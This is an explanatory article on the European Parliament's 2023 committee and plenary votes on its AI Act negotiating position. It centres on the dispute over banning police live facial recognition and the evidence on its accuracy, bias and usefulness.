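# The European Parliament's votes of May and June 2023 on its negotiating position for the AI Act

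## What Parliament was voting on

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union law that sets common rules for the sale and use of AI systems in all member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. Two European Parliament committees voted jointly on Parliament's changes to the proposal on 11 May 2023. The plenary, the full chamber of 705 seats, voted on 14 June, with 499 votes for, 28 against and 93 abstentions. These votes set Parliament's negotiating position, or mandate, the amendments that its negotiators defend in talks with the member states. The main dispute was over the provision on whether police could ever use live facial recognition in public places.

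### From proposal to negotiating position

The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, the usual route for EU laws. The Commission drafts a proposal, and both Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, made up of national ministers, must agree on the text before it becomes law. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, describes the two as deciding "on an equal footing". Each therefore settles its own version first, and negotiators from both then meet the Commission in trilogues, closed talks to work out a common text.

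In Parliament, a committee does the detailed work on a bill, and one of its members, the rapporteur, leads that work. The AI Act concerned more than one committee. It regulates products, which are the responsibility of the internal market committee (IMCO), and it affects policing and privacy, which are the responsibility of the civil liberties committee (LIBE). Rule 58 of the Rules of Procedure in force that May (European Parliament, 2023) allows the Conference of Presidents to order a joint procedure when a subject of major importance falls "indissociably" within the remit of several committees. The Conference consists of Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups. Under the joint procedure, the rapporteurs write a single draft report, which the committees examine and vote on together, with their chairs presiding jointly.

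IMCO's rapporteur was Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the centre-left S&D group, and LIBE's was Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal Renew group. They presented their draft in April 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a note to ministers, reported that the committees planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023, but they did not vote until May.

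The whole chamber voted on amendments to the AI Act under Rule 59(4). Under this procedure, members vote on each contested amendment and then on the draft law as amended. This allowed the centre-right EPP group to challenge the ban on live facial recognition by amendment without opposing the rest of the bill. A committee can sometimes open trilogues based on its own report instead. Under Rule 71, it decides to do so by a majority of its members, and the decision is announced at the chamber's next session. Talks may then start unless enough members ask for a vote by the end of the following day.

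Adopting the whole text would normally have concluded Parliament's first reading. Under Rule 59(4), however, the chamber can refer a matter back to the responsible committee for negotiations with the other institutions if a committee chair, a rapporteur, a political group or a sufficient number of members proposes it. Parliament did this on 14 June, so its first reading stayed open. The rapporteurs would lead the negotiating team, which would include members from every political group that wished to take part. Any provisional deal would need approval from the two committees and then the plenary, so members could expect to vote again on a changed text. In the negotiations, Parliament's team would oppose any exception that members had voted down in June.

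### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

In its draft, the Commission set stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. It proposed to ban practices that it considered a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods or rights. Its examples included social scoring by governments and toys whose voice assistants encourage children to do dangerous things.

The category below banned systems was high-risk systems, which companies could sell if they met a set of requirements. The Commission's high-risk category included software that scores exams, AI in robot-assisted surgery, tools police use to assess the reliability of evidence, and systems that check travel documents at borders. Providers would have to control the quality of their data, keep records, give users adequate information, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy and security. They would also have to register stand-alone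 high-risk systems in a public EU database.

For limited-risk systems, the Commission proposed only what the briefing *Artificial intelligence act* calls "very light transparency obligations". The remaining systems, such as spam filters and AI-enabled video games, would have no new obligations. The Commission expected the vast majority of AI systems to fall into this lowest tier.

The Commission listed live facial recognition by police among the banned practices but allowed it under certain conditions.

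### Article 5(1)(d) and its three exceptions

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their face, gait or another bodily trait with a database. The Commission distinguished real-time use, which identifies people as they pass a camera, from retrospective use ("post" in the legal texts), which identifies them later from recorded footage. Article 5 of the proposal listed the banned practices, and its paragraph 1(d) covered only real-time use.

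The European Parliament (2024) printed the Commission's wording beside its own in the official version of the text it adopted in June, which carries the reference P9_TA(2023)0236. The Commission's point (d) banned real-time identification "in publicly accessible spaces for the purpose of law enforcement", except where it was strictly necessary for one of these objectives:

- searching for particular people who may be victims of crime, missing children among them;
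- preventing a terrorist attack, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety;
- detecting, locating, identifying or prosecuting the perpetrator or suspect of an offence on the list used for the European arrest warrant, provided that the member state's law sets a maximum sentence of at least three years for it.

The ban was narrow even before the exceptions. It covered only law enforcement, so it did not stop a supermarket from scanning its customers' faces live for its own commercial purposes. It also covered only physical places open to the public, such as streets, stations, shops and cinemas, not homes, offices or anything online.

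Three further paragraphs set conditions for using an exception. Police had to weigh the harm likely to result from not using the system against the consequences of using it for the rights of everyone concerned, and to keep to limits on when, where and on whom they used it. A judge or an independent administrative authority had to authorise each use in advance, and could do so only on objective evidence or clear indications that it was necessary and proportionate. In a justified emergency, however, police could start using the system without authorisation and request it during or after the use.

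The exceptions would have applied only in member states that passed a national law allowing real-time identification and setting the detailed rules. Each state would also have decided which of the objectives and which offences to allow it for, so the same police operation could have been lawful in one country and illegal in another.

### What Parliament did to it

Amendment 220 ended the sentence after "publicly accessible spaces", which removed both the clause allowing exceptions and the phrase limiting the ban to law enforcement. Amendments 221, 222 and 223 deleted the three objectives. Amendments 229, 230 and 231 deleted the paragraphs on safeguards, authorisation and national laws, which no longer had any exceptions to regulate.

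The remaining text banned real-time remote biometric identification in public places by anyone, for any purpose. It would have stopped police from using the technology to look for a missing child and a shopping centre from using it to spot known shoplifters. Later argument about the vote has mostly concerned police, but Parliament was also proposing to ban use by private companies and by public bodies outside law enforcement, which the Commission had not proposed to prohibit.

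Parliament adjusted the surrounding definitions to match. In the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles that give reasons and guide interpretation, it added sports grounds, schools, universities and festivals to the examples of publicly accessible places (Amendment 26). It also made clear there that an operator could not avoid the definition by putting up warning signs or enrolling people beforehand (Amendment 24). Amendment 193 excluded verification, which Parliament did not want to ban. Verification is a one-to-one check, such as when a gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport.

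The Commission's ban did not cover retrospective use. In Amendment 227, Parliament prohibited the use of remote biometric identification to analyse recorded footage of public places, but this ban had an exception for law enforcement. Police would need judicial authorisation beforehand, and the search would have to be targeted and strictly necessary in connection with a specific serious crime that had already taken place. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, described the judge's approval and the serious crime as alternatives, but the amendment joins them with "and", so police would have needed both.

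The amendment also defined "serious crime" by reference to Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers areas of cross-border crime such as terrorism, human trafficking, drug trafficking and organised crime, but not murder as such. Read literally, the exception would not have allowed police to run a face search on stored street footage after an ordinary killing, which is stricter than the phrase in Parliament's press releases suggests.

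The member states had taken a different position. In the general approach it adopted on 6 December 2022, the Council of the EU (2022) kept the ban on police use of real-time remote biometric identification systems, but it also kept the exceptions and clarified the objectives for which police could use such systems. It also excluded national security, defence and military purposes from the Act.

### The rest of the position

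Live facial recognition took up a few lines in a document of several hundred amendments. Parliament added four other practices to the list of bans:

- predicting whether a person or group will commit an offence on the basis of profiling, personality traits, location or past criminal behaviour (Amendment 224);
- building or expanding facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or from CCTV footage (Amendment 225);
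- inferring people's emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education (Amendment 226);
- sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics on the basis of biometric data (Amendment 217), with an exemption for approved therapeutic uses to which the person has consented.

Parliament also widened bans that the Commission had proposed. The Commission's ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities and those acting on their behalf, and Parliament removed that limit (Amendment 218).

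The definition of an AI system determines what all these rules cover. The Commission had defined AI as software developed with techniques listed in an annex, which it would have had the power to update. Parliament removed both the list and the power. Amendment 165 instead defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with varying levels of autonomy and generates predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. The wording is close to the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the accompanying recital gives alignment with international organisations as one of its aims. Without a list, the boundary between AI and ordinary software is less certain, and Parliament tried to clarify it in the same recital by pointing to capabilities such as learning, reasoning and modelling.

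Parliament partly loosened the Commission's proposal on high-risk systems. The Commission classed a stand-alone system as high-risk if its use appeared in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas. Under Amendment 234, the system would also have to pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, or, for critical infrastructure, to the environment. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk could send the national authority a written notification giving its reasons, and the authority would have three months to object (Amendment 235). A provider that misclassified its system and put it on the market before that deadline risked a fine (Amendment 236). The provider would therefore make the first judgment, even though it has the most to gain from a lenient one.

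Parliament lengthened the list of high-risk systems. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's summary of the June text, mentions additions including systems for influencing elections, systems that decide who is eligible for health or life insurance, software that detects cheating in exams, and the recommender systems of major social media platforms. Parliament also wanted most organisations that deploy a high-risk system to assess its impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty would fall on the employer, bank or public agency using the system, whereas the Commission had placed most of the burden on the companies that make such systems.

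The Commission's draft, written a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, had no category for the models behind such products. Parliament created one, the foundation model, which Amendment 168 defines as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, the press release on the committee vote of 11 May, lists the duties of these models' providers. They would have to assess and mitigate risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, meet design, information and environmental requirements, and register their models in the EU database. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that AI had produced the content, design the model so that it does not generate illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used for training. Parliament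 exempted many open-source AI components from the Act, but not foundation models (Amendment 164).

Finally, Parliament gave rights to people affected by AI systems. They could complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, and go to court if the authority did not deal with the complaint (Amendment 133). They could also ask for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affected their rights or socio-economic well-being. Amendment 134 adds that whoever gives the explanation should take into account how much an average consumer knows.

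## The votes of 11 May and 14 June 2023

The political groups needed several months of talks to agree on this text. Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, later credited the negotiators with settling 3,300 amendments. The groups reached their agreement on 27 April 2023, after putting off the committee vote several times, according to *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position* in Agence Europe's daily bulletin. The EPP still opposed the ban on live facial recognition, so the committees voted on that point separately.

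### The committee vote of 11 May

IMCO and LIBE adopted the whole text by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the official record, the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023). The press release that the Parliament issued that day gives 84 votes in favour, but the official record is more reliable because it lists every member by name.

| Group | For | Against | Abstaining |
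|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| S&D | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| ID | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| ECR | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Non-attached | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 7 | 12 |

Some of the dissenters explained their views a month later in speeches and written statements, which are in the verbatim record of the plenary debate of 13 June, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). Arba Kokalari, one of the two EPP members who voted against, wanted police to be able to use AI in real time to stop terrorist attacks and kidnappings. Andrus Ansip of the Renew group, who abstained, opposed a complete ban on live facial recognition.

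The Left wanted stricter rules. Cornelia Ernst wanted to ban facial recognition on recorded as well as live footage. Kateřina Konečná complained that systems for choosing job applicants or deciding on dismissals would not automatically count as high-risk. Both had voted against the text in committee.

Reports differ on the result of the separate vote on biometric identification. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reports 58 votes for the ban, 10 against and 36 abstentions. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, gave the result as 57:36:10. Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote* presents his figure as the result on the whole bill, but this cannot be correct because only seven members opposed the bill.

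The two counts contain the same numbers in a different order, except for a difference of one vote. If Breyer followed the usual order of for, against and abstaining, then 36 members opposed the ban and 10 abstained. This is more plausible than Agence Europe's count, under which at least 19 of the 29 members the EPP had at the final vote would have abstained, stayed away or supported the ban, although the group had fought it throughout. The committees' published roll call covers only the final vote, so it cannot confirm either count.

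On either count, a majority of those voting supported the ban. The rapporteurs had told Agence Europe that the result could be close. S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left together had 57 members at the final vote, enough to pass the ban without votes from the right.

### What the EPP proposed in June

The European Parliament (2023) issued the committees' text as report A9-0188/2023, dated 22 May. Members had until 7 June to table amendments for the plenary, according to Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote*. The EPP used this opportunity to reopen the question it had lost in committee.

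The EPP's proposal would have let police use live identification to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack, or detect criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant, according to the Euronews article *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023). These three uses closely followed the Commission's exceptions. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, also linked the two proposals in the debate, praising the Commission's as "very balanced".

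EPP members described the plan differently. Andreas Schwab, a German member, mentioned only two exceptions, for missing children and terrorism. Geoffroy Didier, a French member, added a third, for the arrest of people for offences punishable by at least three years in prison. This was potentially much wider than the other two because it depended on the length of the possible sentence rather than on an emergency.

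They also described stricter safeguards than the Commission's. Pilar del Castillo Vera said that every use should require a judge's authorisation and a time limit. Krzysztof Hetman said that only an independent court should be able to give permission, and Tom Vandenkendelaere wanted that permission beforehand, with limits on place as well as time. The Commission had also allowed an administrative authority to give approval and, in emergencies, allowed approval after police had started using the system. The European Parliament's record gives these conditions in the members' own descriptions, not in the wording of an amendment.

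The EPP also proposed a new recital stating that in extraordinary circumstances the "substantial benefits to society, persons and particularly children's safety and life" could outweigh the risks of live identification. A recital cannot create an exception to a ban in an article, but this one could have given Parliament's negotiators grounds for accepting an exception in the trilogues.

Some EPP members did not press the point. Deirdre Clune, who opened the debate for the group, did not mention biometric identification. Sirpa Pietikäinen, a Finnish member, wrote that a precautionary approach to facial recognition was appropriate.

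### How rejecting a deletion could restore the exceptions

If the chamber rejects a committee amendment and adopts no replacement, the Commission's original wording stays. The EPP could therefore bring back the exceptions without writing new ones, because a majority against Amendments 220 to 223 would have kept the Commission's point (d) with all three. A group can ask for a separate vote on an amendment so that its members can reject that change and still support the rest of the report.

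Rejecting these four amendments would have had a wider effect than the EPP's speakers described. Without Amendment 220, Parliament would also have lost its ban on live identification by shops and other private companies. To restore the Commission's safeguards, members would have had to reject Amendments 229 to 231 as well. That would have brought back the Commission's looser rules on authorisation, so the court-only approval Hetman wanted would still have needed new wording.

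### Whether the EPP broke an agreement

Other groups objected to the EPP's tactics as well as its policy. Biometric Update's *Everyone has an opinion about AI policies and regulations* and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, both report that the four main groups had agreed in April not to table amendments, with an exception that gave the EPP some flexibility on remote biometric identification. Both rely on the news site Euractiv. The European Conservative, a magazine, wrote that the bill had passed easily through committee because members assumed that no major new amendments would follow.

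In the debate on 13 June, Petar Vitanov of S&D accused the EPP of watering down what the committees had agreed. Clare Daly of The Left said EPP members should be ashamed of "reneging on the hard hours of negotiation at committee". Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens asked Schwab whether he found it acceptable to stab his own rapporteur in the back.

Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reports that the EPP had obtained an exception in the negotiations letting police search recorded footage with a court's authorisation. The article places this compromise after the EPP's defeat on 11 May, but the text that the committees adopted that day already contained the exception, so the groups must have agreed on it earlier. From the other groups' point of view, the EPP had accepted a concession on recorded footage and was now asking for live use as well.

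Schwab replied that the EPP was betraying nobody, because it had requested a separate vote on its two exceptions, as it had in committee. He added that it had been clear from the start that many members, well beyond his own group, wanted police to be able to act faster in these cases than the report allowed.

Much of this reply is accurate. The committees had voted separately on live identification, and Euractiv reported that the other groups had allowed the EPP some freedom on it. The new recital went beyond a request for a separate vote, although flexibility to table amendments could have covered that too. It is less clear whether the other groups had agreed to let the EPP try again in plenary after it lost in committee. Agence Europe reported that the move came as a surprise within Parliament. Neither Schwab nor his critics quoted the terms of the April agreement in the debate.

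After the vote, Benifei sided with the critics and accused the EPP of trying to "politicise" the issue. He told journalists, "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face," Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report.

### The defeat of the EPP's amendments

The plenary decided by a majority of the votes cast, so abstentions counted for neither side. Members upheld the ban on live identification by 335 votes to 235 and rejected the EPP's recital by 327 to 233. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban* reports that all the EPP amendments to restore the Commission's exceptions failed.

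HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023), a list on a website that tracks roll-call votes in Parliament, helps match these results to the texts. It groups Amendments 220 to 223 as one item under Article 5(1)(d). The 335 votes were very probably for this item, since these amendments removed the exceptions. The recital was probably Amendment 800, which the list places after recital 18, where the Commission's proposal discussed live identification by police. Both matches are inferences because the list does not show the vote counts beside the amendment numbers.

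Parliament also voted separately on Amendment 227, which proposed a ban on searches of recorded footage, with an exception for police. Rejecting the amendment would have left these searches with no ban. Parliament kept both the ban and the exception.

Bloomberg's *EU Lawmakers Vote to Limit AI Use, Ban Public Face-Scanning* (2023) says the EPP's amendments failed "overwhelmingly", which overstates the result. About 41% of those who voted for or against the complete ban opposed it. The EPP held about 177 seats, so even if all its members had voted against the ban, at least 58 of the 235 votes against it came from outside the group. Schwab was right that members of other groups also wanted exceptions. In the debate, Alessandro Panza of ID had urged members not to fear using AI against terrorism, and Ansip of Renew wanted courts to be able to authorise live use for especially serious crimes.

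### Attempts to add further bans

Other members wanted the ban to go further. HowTheyVote.eu lists several proposals to add points after the ban on live identification, including Amendments 772, 773 and 776 (identical to Amendment 790). It also lists Amendments 778 to 780, which would have added paragraphs later in Article 5. The site does not describe them, but members had said in the debate what they thought was missing.

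Karen Melchior of Renew asked colleagues to ban automated decisions on migration and behaviour-recognition systems that she considered pseudo-scientific. Breyer had already complained in May that the committees' text would let authorities monitor people in public and report supposedly abnormal conduct. Ernst said her group would not support rules that helped perfect human rights violations at the EU's external borders. Konečná wanted to ban using AI to monitor employees at work without their consent. She and Ernst had tabled a series of amendments, and Konečná said she could not support the report unless these passed.

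The EPP's Sara Skyttedal said she hoped the chamber would reject the migration amendments, arguing that the left wanted to stop Europe from using AI to strengthen border surveillance and control migration.

The digital-rights organisation Access Now welcomed the ban on live facial recognition but, in *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), criticised the lack of similar protection for migrants. Its policy analyst Caterina Rodelli said that Parliament had "drawn a thick line between the haves and the have nots", according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*. Parliament's position banned emotion recognition in border management but did not include the bans on AI in migration that some members and organisations had sought.

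### The final vote and the first trilogue

According to the transcript of the sitting, the European Parliament's *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), Tudorache asked members for "a powerful mandate" before the final vote. They adopted the amended text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, so 620 members of the 705-seat Parliament took part. According to Benifei, a very large majority of the EPP supported the report, which still contained the ban the group had just tried to weaken.

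Members then approved Tudorache's request for referral back to committee, which allowed talks to begin. The first trilogue opened that evening. Benifei said that the result had strengthened Parliament's position on mass surveillance, but Bloomberg reported that several member states considered the police exceptions non-negotiable. Spain was due to take over the Council's rotating presidency in July and had made finishing the AI Act its main digital priority.

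## The dispute over live facial recognition by police

In the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, members on both sides rejected constant surveillance of the public. Schwab, defending the EPP's exceptions, said that total live surveillance with AI must stay illegal, and Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish member of his group, said much the same, according to the European Parliament's record. The two sides disagreed over whether police could identify people live in a few serious cases without creating constant surveillance. Some members also doubted that searching recorded footage was any safer.

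### The argument for exceptions

Lenaers told the chamber that members should consider how AI can protect people, as well as how to protect people from AI. He said every second counts when a child goes missing, because 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing. On this view, a complete ban would stop police from looking for the child's face on station cameras while the child might still be alive.

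Opponents repeatedly compared live facial recognition with surveillance in China. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish EPP member, complained that they were using the comparison to silence debate about legitimate security concerns, when the EPP was proposing specific exceptions in states governed by the rule of law. Virkkunen wanted to allow live use only after a court decision and only where people's health or safety was in serious danger. Schwab said that countries that had suffered from terrorism had their own outlook on it, which Parliament should respect. Didier accused left-wing groups of putting ideology above security.

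Ansip, the Renew member who opposed a complete ban, was concerned about industry as well as crime. He argued in a written statement that laws should limit how people use a technology instead of banning it, and that nobody would develop live facial recognition in Europe if nobody could use it there.

Eurosmart, which represents Europe's digital security companies, also called for a return to the Commission's three exceptions. It argued that Europe had regulated search engines and mobile phones without banning them, even though they too could be used for mass surveillance. It opposed a ban on exporting remote biometric identification systems as well, saying this would leave the world market to suppliers from countries with weaker privacy rules.

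Eurosmart went further than the EPP on recorded footage. It wanted to delete Amendment 227, which required a judge's approval before police searched recordings, arguing that investigators need to examine evidence quickly. To show that such searches work, it cited 1,500 identifications made since late 2016 with Interpol's facial recognition system. That total combines terrorists, other criminals, fugitives, persons of interest and missing people, so it does not show how many serious crimes the system helped to solve.

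### The argument for banning only live use

Benifei said that live facial recognition had no proven benefit for public safety but carried proven risks of abuse, discrimination and error, especially for women, children and people who are not white. In his closing speech, he responded to the emergencies the EPP had raised by saying that police could still act "when the worst happens" under the committees' text, because after a crime a judge could let them search recorded footage for the perpetrator.

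His co-rapporteur Tudorache and Svenja Hahn, who spoke for Renew, defended the ban without discussing recorded footage. Tudorache said of mass surveillance, "That's what China does, not us." Hahn called facial recognition very practical for unlocking a phone but said its use to monitor public places did not belong in the EU.

There is a practical reason to treat live facial recognition differently from searches of recorded footage. After a robbery, a judge can look at the evidence and limit a search to one suspect and a few hours of footage. A live system has to scan everyone who passes, before anyone knows whether the wanted person is there.

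Other supporters of the ban worried about who might control the technology in future. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Greens, asked colleagues to imagine the worst politician in their own country controlling such a system. Lagodinsky said that Russian police had used facial recognition to drag people out of the metro for political reasons, and that they too had been applying criminal law. Court approval would protect people less under a government that had weakened the courts, which is also when they would most need protection.

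However, Benifei's reassurance had a gap, because the crimes for which Amendment 227 allowed searches did not include kidnapping as such. On a literal reading, police could have searched recordings for a child taken by traffickers, but not for one who had been abducted by a neighbour or had wandered off. The EPP could have pressed this point much harder.

### The argument for banning searches of recordings too

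Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group, supported the bill as a whole but, like Ernst, wanted to ban facial recognition in public places both for live use and for searches of recordings. He expected exceptions to grow from terrorists and missing children to serious crime and then to other suspects, until everyone was under surveillance.

Rights groups made a more general case. In *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, welcomed the vote but regretted the police exception for recorded footage, since later searches could be as harmful as live ones. Amnesty International (2023) argued that no technical fix could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights law.

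A live alert tells police where someone is now, whereas a search of several weeks of recordings can show which protests, bars or places of worship they visited. A submission to the German parliament, the Bundestag, similarly criticised the AI Act's distinction between live and retrospective searches. It argued that timing does not determine how far a search intrudes on people's rights and recommended banning both kinds.

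Audits of British police since then lend this some support. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited five forces and found that live use complied better with data protection rules than later searches did. Later searches need no van or warning sign, so the public is less likely to notice them. But a ban on both would also take away a method that helps identify people after a crime, and neither Ernst nor Rooken said in the debate what should replace it.

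### Whether live use catches people whom later searches would miss

Lenaers gave no source for his 76%, but it matches a figure in the *2006 Child Abduction Murder Study* by the Washington State Attorney General's Office. Researchers added 175 solved American cases to more than 600 they had reviewed for an earlier report. In 76% of the missing-child murders they studied, the child was dead within three hours.

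Lenaers quoted the figure correctly, but it covers only murdered children, not the many who survive. Such murders are also rare. *Case Management for Missing Children Homicide Investigation, Executive Summary* (Hanfland, Keppel and Weis, 1997) cites estimates of about 100 murders a year in the United States of children abducted by strangers.

The study also found that in nearly 60% of cases, more than two hours passed between someone realising that the child was missing and the police hearing of it. A press release from the same Washington State Attorney General's Office gives the figure as nearly 50%. On either figure, police had less than one of the three hours left in about half the cases. They would then have needed a photograph, a judge's permission and a camera in the right place, although more than half the abductions took place within three blocks of the child's home.

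*Investigative Case Management for Missing Children Homicides* (Brown, Keppel and colleagues, 2006) concludes from the same research that fast police action is essential. This supports Lenaers's point about speed, but it makes the prior court approval that other EPP members promised harder to defend. The Commission's emergency procedure, which let police start without permission, would have suited a three-hour deadline better but was a weaker safeguard.

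Live cameras have a clearer advantage in finding fugitives, because a live alert lets officers stop a wanted person on the spot, while a recording shows only where that person was. The best recent evidence comes from Britain, which is outside the EU and where police regularly use live facial recognition. *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, a 2026 press release from London's Metropolitan Police, reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, 24% of them for offences involving violence against women and girls. Police charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people.

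These figures make it hard to maintain Benifei's statement that live cameras had no proven benefit. However, they do not settle the argument over the EPP's main examples. The force's account of its successes mentions wanted offenders, but no missing child found or terrorist attack prevented. It is therefore relevant mostly to the third and widest exception, for suspects. A count of arrests also does not show how many of these people police would have found anyway.

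The results also depend heavily on where police put the cameras. In Croydon, in south London, police attached them to lampposts and similar structures for six months. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports 173 arrests, or one for every 35 minutes of use, and a 10.5% fall in local crime compared with the same months a year earlier. Crime can fall for many reasons, so that comparison doesn't show how much of the fall, if any, was due to the cameras. Thirty-seven of the arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions, which would probably not have qualified under the Commission's list of serious offences.

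In a trial at London railway stations, police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces but made no arrests directly from facial recognition, according to Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

Breyer had told the chamber that biometric mass surveillance had never found a terrorist or prevented an attack. *Artificial intelligence*, the version of the speech on his website, gives no source for this. One documented case would disprove the claim, but the obvious candidates involve searches of stored images, not live cameras. Interpol makes its identifications this way, as did a journalist who identified a former member of the Red Army Faction, a German militant group, in a case described in Biometric Update's *Draft bill allowing German police to search web with facial recognition panned*. These examples do not refute Breyer's claim, but it remains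 unproven.

### How often the cameras flag the wrong person

Breyer also spoke of "up to 99%" false suspicions, again without a source. The English text on his website mistranslates his German as saying that 99% of citizens are falsely reported as suspects. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance*, a press release about an earlier vote, had already used the phrase "error rates of up to 99%".

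Figures like Breyer's often seem to contradict police statistics because the two sides measure different things. The false-alert rate is the share of innocent passers-by whom the system flags. Breyer's figure makes sense only as the share of alerts that are wrong. If very few passers-by are on the police's list, most alerts can be wrong even when the false-alert rate is tiny.

**Illustration with invented numbers.** Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 10 of them are wanted, and the system detects 8 of those 10.

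- With a false-alert rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 100 of the 99,990 others. Of 108 alerts, 100 are wrong, or 93%.
- With a false-alert rate of 0.001%, it flags about 1 innocent person. Of 9 alerts, 1 is wrong, or 11%.

The general formula is:

share of wrong alerts = false alerts ÷ (false alerts + correct alerts)

The number of false alerts depends on the size of the crowd and the false-alert rate, while the number of correct alerts depends on how many wanted people pass and what share of them the system detects. The table keeps the crowd at 100,000 and the detection rate at 80%, and varies the false-alert rate and the number of wanted people who pass.

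| Wanted people in the crowd | Wrong alerts at a 0.1% false-alert rate | Wrong alerts at a 0.001% false-alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 56% |
| 10 | 93% | 11% |
| 100 | 56% | 1% |

Breyer's 99% is therefore possible when very few wanted people walk past, and even an accurate system can reach it when almost none do. *Unprovoked mass surveillance*, an article on the German technology site heise online, argues that statistical laws make this problem hard to correct in mass screening. But a low enough false-alert rate can largely overcome it if enough wanted people walk past.

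Between September 2024 and September 2025, London's system scanned more than three million faces and produced 10 false alerts, or 0.0003% of faces scanned, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests for the same period. If each of those arrests followed a correct alert, only about 1% of alerts were wrong, far below Breyer's figure.

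*1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, reports that by June 2026 the railway trial had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. The false-alert rate, about 0.0003%, was about the same as for the system used on London's streets, but the railway system found nobody the police were looking for.

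Police can influence how often a live facial recognition system makes mistakes through the alert threshold and the watchlist. The system gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert when the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed, and arrest figures do not show how many are missed. Each face added to the watchlist, the set of faces that police are looking for, creates another chance of a false match. A search for one missing child would therefore produce fewer false alerts than a search for thousands of suspects, but it could find only one person.

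London officers check each alert before acting, and the Metropolitan Police say that none of the 12 false alerts "last year" led to an arrest. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that critics point to a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, but it does not specify whether the match was live. Even without an arrest, a false alert can lead officers to stop someone in the street who has done nothing wrong.

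### Who gets flagged by mistake

Eight of London's 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved black people. The London force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, BBC News reports.

Whether that is right depends on how many of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, a system equally likely to misidentify people of any race would flag black people in at least eight of 10 false alerts about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, this would happen about once in 2,400 times. The makeup of the watchlist could also affect the result, since people are more likely to be confused with others who look like them. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of any bias, but they are no reason to dismiss Benifei's concern.

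Controlled tests can help because researchers know who is in the crowd and can count the people the system misses. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the system used by London's Metropolitan Police. According to the force's own summary, the laboratory found the system accurate and balanced across ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses, which are at least 0.6 and typically 0.64. That finding applies to one system at those settings, and a lower threshold could give a different result.

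Essex Police paused live facial recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In 2023 Benifei described discrimination as proven, but the British evidence suggests that the risk of discrimination varies with the system and its settings, and that police have to keep testing for it.

### Whether an exception means watching everyone

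To find one person, live facial recognition scans everyone who passes the camera. In Croydon, the system compared the faces of 470,000 people with a police database and deleted the images of those who did not match, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Deletion limits what police can do with the data later, but the system still checks everyone's identity. Big Brother Watch (2025) calls live facial recognition a "mass surveillance tool" for this reason.

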